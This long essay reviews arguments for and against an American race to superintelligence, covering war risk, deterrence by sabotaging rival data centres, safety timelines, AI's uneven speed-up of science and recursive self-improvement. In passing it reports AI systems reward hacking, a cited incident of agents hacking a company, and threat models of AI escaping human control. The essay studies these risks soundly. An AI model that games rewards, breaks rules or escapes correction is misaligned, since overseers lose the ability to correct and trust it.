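Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine two beliefs behind the call for a race. One is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The other is that governments know this and put their own survival first, since a government that saw no threat would have no reason to race. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both beliefs are true, a race would make war, loss of control and tyranny at home more likely. They do not try to show that either belief is true.

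A decisive advantage would have to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, so China or Russia would have reason to see an American project to gain one as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete, hoping the war would stay limited. It might also try to steal the research. The United States therefore faces a dilemma, because its rivals can keep up if spying works and have more reason to attack if it fails.

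Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war, and reject all of them:

- **The rival does not realise what superintelligence could do.** In that case it is not racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- **The United States keeps its project secret.** This is unlikely, because the project would need so much electricity, equipment and staff.
- **The rival thinks that it could still win.** It might then decide not to risk a war, but the race would have to be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

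The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because spying might help a rival without letting it catch up, and a rival might decide not to attack because it feared American retaliation or doubted that the project would work.

Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct an AI that acts in ways they did not intend. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is. They argue that it would be worse if the beliefs that motivate a race are true, because an AI able to defeat any military would also be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. Loss of control would probably also be more likely, because an AI that gives a decisive advantage would have to outclass rival AI systems as well as armies, which suggests that it had improved very quickly. Methods that controlled one version might fail on a much stronger version soon afterwards.

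The danger at home arises even if the AI obeys. A small group that controlled it could overpower its own government as well as a foreign one, which would make a coup much easier. Soldiers can refuse illegal orders, but an AI would do so only if its designers had built it to. A fast, secret project would give the public and Congress little chance to insist on this. Racing could therefore destroy the liberal democracy that Aschenbrenner and Amodei want it to protect.

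These dangers alone would not stop a race, as one of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, they will go ahead. Each side's decision therefore depends heavily on what it expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the contest is a trust game, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. These arguments would not persuade officials who thought they could win without a war and keep control of what they built.

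### Defeat, war and loss of control

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall and two co-authors warn of three risks. The simplest is that the United States could lose. At most one country can win, and starting a race might provoke a rival that ends up ahead. This is a good reason not to start a race, but a weaker reason to stay out of one that a rival has already begun.

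The second risk is war, which could start without a planned attack on anyone's data centres. Governments can count each other's missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure each other's AI, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. Secret cyberattacks could leave one side's forces weaker than its leaders knew. Automated weapons would leave less time to think in a crisis, and some governments might let AI take part in decisions about nuclear launches. Taiwan's factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

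The third risk, loss of control, is the only one without precedent in older arms races. Developers train AI partly by rewarding the results they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Rendall and colleagues say AI systems already break rules in this way, citing August 2026 reports that OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. The incident does not show that a superintelligence would try to take power. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI of some kind would emerge by 2043.

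A race could also lead officials to accept more risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that in an AI race, officials might accept a chance of 10 percent or more of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

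Racing can harm a country even without a catastrophe. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that the value of AI depends on how much of the benefit remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption. A country could therefore adopt AI faster than its rival and still gain less from it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to prevent a race by threatening to sabotage anyone who tries to win it. They are not opposed to competition. Schmidt chaired the NSCAI, Wang founded Scale AI, and their paper recommends making more chips and drones at home. What they oppose is an attempt by one state to use AI to dominate the rest. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It would work as follows:

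1. A state starts a project to build superintelligence before anyone else.
2. Its rivals find out through spying or inspections.
3. They conclude that they are in danger either way, because the AI will serve the state that built it or escape control.
4. They sabotage the project, secretly at first, by corrupting its training data or the model itself. If that fails, they launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and as a last resort they bomb the data centres.
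5. States expect this response, so they do not start such projects.

The TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* asks readers to imagine that China has overtaken American laboratories and is close to superintelligence. An American who would want to stop China in that position can see why China might want to stop the United States.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states can already make this threat, because no state can protect its data centres. No defence can currently stop a hypersonic missile from hitting a data centre above ground. Building underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal employees could still get in. For the same reason, Hendrycks and colleagues reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. China could watch the site by satellite and would not wait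 for the project to succeed. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the abilities it would ban and no state could check that the others were complying.

To keep sabotage from leading to war, they want governments to say in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities and developing better cyberweapons, so that states need missiles less. They see the standoff as temporary, because the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections.

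**Detection.** States can threaten only the projects they know about. Large data centres are easy to see, but better chips and algorithms may eventually let developers do the same work in smaller ones. For this reason, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect deterrence to slow AI only temporarily. They also worry that a government might fire missiles at a data centre because it mistakenly believed that its rival was training an advanced system there. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine the code at a site and report only whether the owner was breaking the rules, which would protect the owner's secrets. This might prevent some mistaken attacks, but it would not help to find hidden sites.

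**Red lines.** It is hard to say what would justify an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and the same chips can serve customers or train a new model. Hendrycks and colleagues list the choice of thresholds among the problems with no purely technical solution. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, deterrence also requires the main governments to all believe that AI beyond a certain point is intolerable. A government that did not believe this might cross the line without expecting an attack. In an article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis set out changes the proposal would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

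**Willingness to attack.** A threat deters only if the other side believes it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over AI work that looked harmless. They cite work by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, and "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work" by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney. American or Chinese leaders might also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it was too late to act. But Rendall and colleagues think that leaders might risk war, as they did in the Cuban missile crisis, if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

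Hendrycks and colleagues reply that sabotage can stay secret and need not involve missiles. They add that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so the example supports the sceptics at least as well. Secret sabotage may become harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few cyberattacks have severely damaged a chosen target, even in wartime, and AI could help developers find and fix the flaws that hackers exploit. Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to protect their models better against theft by terrorists, which would make sabotage by other states harder. If hacking no longer worked, states could only threaten missile strikes.

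Other RAND researchers prefer to reduce the fear that leads to attacks. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. This conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which depends on data centres remaining vulnerable. Resilience might make an attack less tempting but could also make a bid for dominance harder to stop.

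Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on deterrence by sabotage. It could give researchers and governments more time to make AI safe, but it could also lead to nuclear war, and they cannot say whether that danger would be greater than in a race.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner treats the danger of losing control of AI as a reason to race. He wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could use part of that lead for safety work. A country two years ahead could pause for six months and still be eighteen months ahead, while a country only two months ahead would end up four months behind. He expected Washington to use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

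How safety research works gives his argument some support. Researchers may learn more about controlling advanced AI once they can study it directly, and it could do part of the research itself. Six months of work with a system close to superintelligence might therefore achieve more than several years with older models.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing leaves less time for safety work along the way. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before the next one replaces it. Competition also leads developers to put more of their staff and computing power into making AI more capable. This objection is strong against racing at full speed until the end, but weaker against Aschenbrenner's plan to race first and slow down later, because the months gained at the end might be worth more than the time lost earlier.

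The plan then depends on whether the leader would slow down. Much safety research consists of testing AI for dangerous abilities and hidden aims. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that these tests are of little use unless someone can halt a system that fails them. Racing makes halting harder because any delay may help the rival. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

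China would also have to let the United States build a large lead. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a rival would be most tempted to attack when it was far behind, but if it still hoped to win, it would be too close for the leader to pause safely. Even after reaching superintelligence, the United States would have to intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or disarm it without unacceptable losses. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would be easy.

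Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, and a technical solution that made AI obedient would prevent only one of them, a takeover by the AI itself. People could still misuse obedient AI to seize power, or start a war to keep a rival from getting it. Society could break down under repeated disruptions, or gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that people no longer had real control. Preventing the others would require laws and international agreements, which take time to negotiate no matter how quickly AI improves.

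Some safety work does not depend on having a lead. No country would benefit if a rival lost control of superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues think any country that learned to control it would have reason to share the method. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Methods for controlling AI could be more sensitive, because an AI that follows instructions reliably is also more useful to an army.

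Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. They think no rival is certain to do so, and that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. Their case against racing is therefore strongest if China has not yet committed to building superintelligence first and American restraint could affect its decision.

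## Whether AI speeds up science in every field

Fields differ in what limits their progress, but the case for racing depends on the assumption that AI raises research output in all of them. A mathematician needs little besides time and ideas. A chemist also has to run experiments, a drug company has to wait to see whether patients recover, and a software company needs people who want its product. AI that thinks quickly could therefore transform mathematics while doing much less for the others.

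### Mathematics

Mathematics has no experiments to wait for, and a computer can check a proof, so an AI model can try thousands of arguments and keep the few that work. The usual checking tool is Lean, a programming language in which each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small section of code called the kernel does the checking, and programmers have written it in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others.

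AI's scores on problems with known answers have risen very quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. When the set launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models. Epoch had by then replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections cannot explain most of the rise.

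Research requires answering questions that nobody has answered yet. To test whether AI can do this, Epoch AI asked the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Paul Erdős's problems, to pick the most interesting and difficult ones still open in August 2026. He chose 68. Under the rules in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026), each model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access, and must write its proof in Lean. Of the first five models, Astra solved two problems and the others solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of over $220,000.

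Yet by 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a single OpenAI release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The fixed-budget runs measure what $300 buys from one model in one attempt. A company can spend far more, use a stronger unreleased model, and publish only its successes. Epoch's rules also make the task harder than ordinary mathematics, because rewriting a proof in Lean can take a great deal of work. One 18-page OpenAI proof about an Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean.

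On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. They came from an unreleased model that the company had begun training only on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science.

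OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The number of manuscripts is therefore no guide to how often the model succeeds. By the end of November, mathematicians had checked only part of the collection:

- OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used, as reported in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).
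- The company revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.
- About 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).
- Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve.

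A Lean proof is strong evidence that a result is true, but it may not match the paper published with it. In September the same model had produced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's.

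The most famous result of the year is also one of the best checked. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. A day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean's users declared "full confidence" in the proof after four checks:

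1. Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

Alpöge chose the general approach. Anthropic's model Claude then supplied key steps in areas where he says he is not yet an expert, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. It is hard to say how much time AI saved. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it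 is correct, people would have had the answer at about the same time without AI.

Mathematicians also want to know why a result is true, since the methods in one proof often help with the next problem. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found an OpenAI manuscript on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. A young number theorist in London found an OpenAI proof that simplified his own work, but he did not know whether anyone understood the proof, according to Vedomosti's summary of Financial Times reporting, *FT* (2026).

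Some announcements have overstated what AI achieved. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how an OpenAI manager wrote in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom had missed. A year later OpenAI said that it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles. The mathematician Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof was of a weak kind that the official statement of the prize problem excludes. He also noted that within hours of the release of the Lean code, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations of it. AI may therefore help people understand the proofs it produces.

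Better mathematics could speed up medicine and engineering, as Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests, but the famous results may do little for either in the near term. Mathematicians had long assumed the Riemann hypothesis was true, and physicists already relied on Yang–Mills theory because its predictions match their data. OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis may matter more. The hypothesis sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem, and researchers in fields from computational biology to database management had assumed it was true. But even if the disproof is correct, it may not provide a faster method that works in practice.

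### Laboratory science

AlphaFold is the standard example of AI speeding up laboratory science. Proteins are chains of molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and finding one shape by experiment could take months or years. In 2020 the company DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict many of these shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them. By July 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, while experimenters had determined fewer than 200,000 structures in the previous fifty years. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

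AlphaFold had advantages that few projects share. Its developers trained it on a public archive of protein shapes that experimenters had built up over five decades, and they could measure its errors by comparing its predictions with shapes found by experiment. A scientist who wants to predict how a new alloy will crack, or how a drug will affect a patient with three other diseases, usually has much less data for training a model and checking its predictions.

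AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. But a company that finds a promising molecule sooner still has to test it on people. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of the molecules AI had helped to discover passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, well above the industry average. About 40 percent passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, close to the usual rate. Few of these drugs had reached the second phase, so that figure could easily change. For now, the results suggest that AI has done more to improve the design of molecules than to identify which ones will work against a disease.

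A dispute in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell what AI contributed to a discovery. Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters's *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). A Copenhagen research group replied that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Both accounts could be true, but if Claude drew on the group's findings, AI shortened the last step of a project that had already taken people years, and any calculation of the project's speed should include those years.

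In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people with physical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks either with leading AI models from mid-2025 or with ordinary internet resources only. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

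AI models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, so the trial is good evidence that a model's high test scores do not automatically give its users laboratory skill. It is weaker evidence that AI gives no help, because the AI group did slightly better on most of the separate tasks and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The participants were also beginners. Trained scientists may know better which questions to ask, and newer models may give better answers.

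### Papers, software and finished work

If AI sped up science generally, scientists who use it should produce more. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao et al., 2026), published in *Nature*, looked for this in about 41 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use also narrowed science as a whole, reducing the range of topics studied by about 5 percent and scientists' engagement with one another's work by 22 percent.

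Productive scientists with large teams may be quicker to take up new tools, so AI did not necessarily triple anyone's output. The study also covers several decades, and much of the AI in it is older and more specialised than today's chatbots. Hao and colleagues' finding that AI draws scientists toward subjects with plentiful data matters more for the claim that AI speeds up science in every field. A country's scientists could write many more papers while neglecting questions on which data are scarce, possibly including some that its armed forces care about.

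In software, AI's gains shrink as work gets closer to the user. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports an estimate by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. It also reports that downloads did not rise to match. Part of the reason is probably that someone still has to decide what to build, test it and make it work with everything else. Users also have limited time to try new programs.

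*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, on whole research projects. Each project began with the question behind an unpublished conference paper. In the two cases studied, agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Still, the results suggest that an agent can carry out every technical step of a project without producing research that specialists accept.

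There is little direct evidence on how much AI increases discoveries in ordinary laboratories. In 2024 a doctoral student at MIT reported that AI had helped a company's scientists discover 44 percent more materials, and that patents had also risen. Many readers accepted the result because it was precise and fitted what they expected. MIT later reviewed the work, said in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

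### How experiments limit the gain

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which scientists spend 60 thinking (including reading, designing and calculating) and 40 running experiments. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the thinking takes 6 days. The experiments still take 40, so the project takes 46 days, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take 40 days, which is 2.5 times faster.

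Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of a project is thinking, and AI makes the thinking *s* times faster, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. The result depends heavily on *p*:

| Share of the project that is thinking | Gain if thinking goes ten times faster | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
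| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

Pure mathematics belongs near the top of the table and long drug trials near the bottom. A 2.2-fold gain would still be very valuable to a government, but it is far less than the tenfold acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast.

People who expect faster progress reply that AI will change the experiments as well. It could pick the most informative ones so that scientists need fewer, replace some with simulations, or use robots to run them overnight. If AI also halved the time for experiments in the example, the project would take 26 days and go about 3.8 times faster. Scientists whose AI did most of the thinking could also run several projects at once. Each project would take as long as before, but they would finish more, provided they had enough laboratory space and equipment.

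AlphaFold shows that a prediction can replace an experiment. Robotic laboratories have a more doubtful record. *An Autonomous Laboratory for the Accelerated Synthesis of Novel Materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that AI-directed robots had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the results and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials, partly because its software had misidentified what the robots produced. The time the robots saved on experiments was partly offset by the time people spent checking the results.

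Some delays in research are harder for AI to remove. Engineers can test how a coating ages by exposing it to heat and salt in a laboratory, but they have to use the coating at sea to learn whether the test was realistic. If AI makes the thinking in research much faster everywhere, the supply of laboratories, trial sites and test ranges will limit progress. A country with more of these facilities could then gain more from AI than a rival with better models, so a lead in AI might not become a lead in science.

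### Ideas that get harder to find

Research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) measured how much harder in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They began with a simple relationship:

growth in technology = research productivity × number of researchers

If growth stays steady while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found this pattern in almost every area it examined. Chipmakers have long doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but doing so came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity fell by half about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort over each such period just to keep growing at the same rate.

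On that trend, research productivity falls by about 40 percent in a decade. The Genesis Mission aims to double it over the same period, which would require AI to make research more than three times as productive as it would otherwise be.

AI could supply the extra researchers. Suppose two countries start level and share no knowledge, but one runs AI models that always give it ten times as many researchers as the other. At first its technology advances ten times as fast, but it uses up the easy ideas sooner and its research productivity falls. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that, across the whole economy, a 1 percent rise in the level of technology makes research about 3.1 percent less productive. At that rate, the ratio between the two countries' technology levels stops growing when the leader is about 2.1 times as advanced. Its research is then a tenth as productive as the follower's,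 because 2.1 to the power of 3.1 is about 10, and this cancels out its tenfold advantage in researchers.

Such a lead would equal roughly half a century of progress at past rates. It would take a long time to build up and would then stop growing, even though the leader still had ten times as many researchers. The lead would keep growing only if the leader's advantage in researchers also kept growing, which could happen through recursive self-improvement.

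The example favors the leader, since it counts an AI researcher as equal to a human one and leaves out experiments and leakage. But the estimate is based on research done by humans. An AI that could read everything ever published might find connections that people have missed, and research might then get harder more slowly than it has in the past.

### What each field shows so far

There is enough evidence to say that AI has greatly sped up work in parts of mathematics and on some prediction problems with plentiful data, but not that it already speeds up every field by a similar amount. In most fields, researchers have not yet made the measurements that could settle the question.

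| Field | What the evidence supports | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Many more solved problems, with understanding some way behind | Solutions per dollar on a fixed list of important open problems, with failures published, and how often later work uses the proofs |
| Predicting protein structures | Very large gains from plentiful data | Confirmed predictions in fields where data are scarce |
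| Hands-on laboratory work | No clear gain for beginners using models from 2025 | A larger randomised trial with trained scientists and current models |
| Drug development | Better early results, but no clear gain in finding drugs that work | Success rates in later trials, and the time from first idea to approval |
| Software | Far more code and somewhat more releases | How much people use the finished programs |
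| Open-ended research | Competent engineering, but results that specialists rejected | Blind review of many human and AI projects on the same questions |

Weapons research matters most to people who want to win the race, but public evidence about it is the scarcest because governments keep much of the work secret. AI can probably help with calculations, such as simulating how air flows around a missile. Engineers still have to build and test prototypes and set up production, so the overall gain is likely to be closer to the gain in drug development than in mathematics. A defence ministry could check this by comparing how long similar programmes with and without AI take to get from a first design to a working prototype.

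## Whether a research lead grows or leaks away

The strong version of the case for racing is true only if the leader's research speeds up more than its rival's and the rival cannot catch up by copying. AI companies already use their models to build better ones, and Chinese laboratories have matched some American advances within months. A simplified model shows how faster research and copying interact.

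### A model of two countries

The model is an illustration and makes no forecast. Give each country a level of technology, *A*, and suppose that research raises it at a speed that depends on the level the country has already reached:

growth in *A* = *A*ᵖ

The power *p* sets how much existing technology helps with further research. Economists often use equations of this form to study AI that improves itself, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explains in his review of the mathematics, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). Suppose the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1.0, with no contact between them.

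| Power *p* | How growth behaves | Leader's level divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Percentage growth slows as technology advances | Falls from 1.1 to about 1.05 at time 2 |
| 1 | Percentage growth stays the same | Stays at 1.1 |
| 2 | Each doubling takes half as long as the one before | Rises from 1.1 to about 1.8 at time 0.8 and 11 at time 0.9 |

The same 10 percent lead can therefore shrink, last or grow without limit. With *p* at 2, the leader reaches a level of 110 by time 0.9, while the follower reaches only 10. Just after that, the formula gives the leader an infinite level of technology, so the model no longer describes anything real.

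Now let the follower copy. Write *L* for the leader's level and *F* for the follower's, and add a term for copying to the follower's growth:

growth in *F* = *F*ᵖ + *m* × (*L* − *F*)

The number *m* is the speed of copying. A follower that is further behind has more to copy, so the term grows with the gap.

When *p* is 1, the two countries' own research grows at the same percentage rate, so any copying moves the ratio towards 1. When *p* is 2, the result depends on how advanced the follower is. Research gives the leader an advantage in percentage growth of *L* − *F*, while copying adds *m* × (*L* − *F*) / *F* to the follower's percentage growth. Copying has the larger effect while *F* is below *m*, so the lead shrinks. Once *F* exceeds *m*, the lead widens.

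Copying matters most while a country's own research is slow. As research speeds up, copying at a fixed speed supplies a shrinking share of progress and eventually cannot keep up. A lead that is shrinking today could therefore start to grow later, even if no one stops the copying.

Copying can still delay that point for a long time. If *m* is 5, the lead falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent by the time the follower reaches level 5. It then widens, but only returns to about 10 percent at time 0.9. Without copying, the leader would by then have been 11 times as advanced as the follower. Copying may also get faster. If AI became good at figuring out how a rival's products work, *m* could stay above *F*, and the lead would never widen.

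### How strong the feedback is

The next step is to find out whether *p* is above 1 for AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating even if developers stopped adding researchers and computing power. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and follow the feedback round a loop:

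1. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute. Tripling their efficiency adds about 7 points to the index.
2. More capable AI makes research more productive, by some percentage for each point.
3. More research produces better algorithms. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort seems to bring about the same percentage increase in efficiency.

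For the loop to sustain itself, each point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Recent experience suggests the gain is about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's engineers said in a later survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points works out to about 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gains.

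Suppose a company increases its research effort by 10 percent. At 9 percent a point, the resulting improvement in AI adds about 6 percent more to the effort, and the next round adds about 3 percent. Later rounds add less and less, and the total increase levels off at roughly 25 percent, more than double the original. At 15 percent a point, each round would add as much as the one before.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same idea as a reproduction number, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. When the number is above 1, improvements grow from one generation of AI to the next. It can pass 1 before anyone notices progress accelerating. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, for instance because companies are buying more chips, so rapid progress alone is poor evidence of a compounding lead.

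The 15 percent threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but one of the estimates they list is ten times. Using that figure in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which the engineers' own estimate would exceed. But research effort has probably grown faster lately than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. They also expect the benefit from each additional point to increase as AI gets better at research. Their calculation gives some reason to think that AI progress is not yet feeding itself, but it does little to rule out that this could start soon.

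According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff mostly used chatbots for short pieces of code between 2023 and 2025, and its coding agents later began to write entire files. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. Despite this increase, the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

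The two findings are consistent. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would go only about 1.35 times faster. People also have to check what Claude produces, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review now holds up work at Anthropic. But Claude's share rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months and could pass the level at which the whole process speeds up sharply.

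Spending on coding agents has also risen quickly at OpenAI, where the median researcher's use went from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August, according to a chart posted by the software developer Simon Willison. Willison (2026) guesses that the steep rise after late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Such spending suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but it does not measure how much sooner the next model arrives.

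A direct test by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, gave a more modest result. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Participants had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated, with much uncertainty, that each 1 percent gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. It then had six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend. They made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

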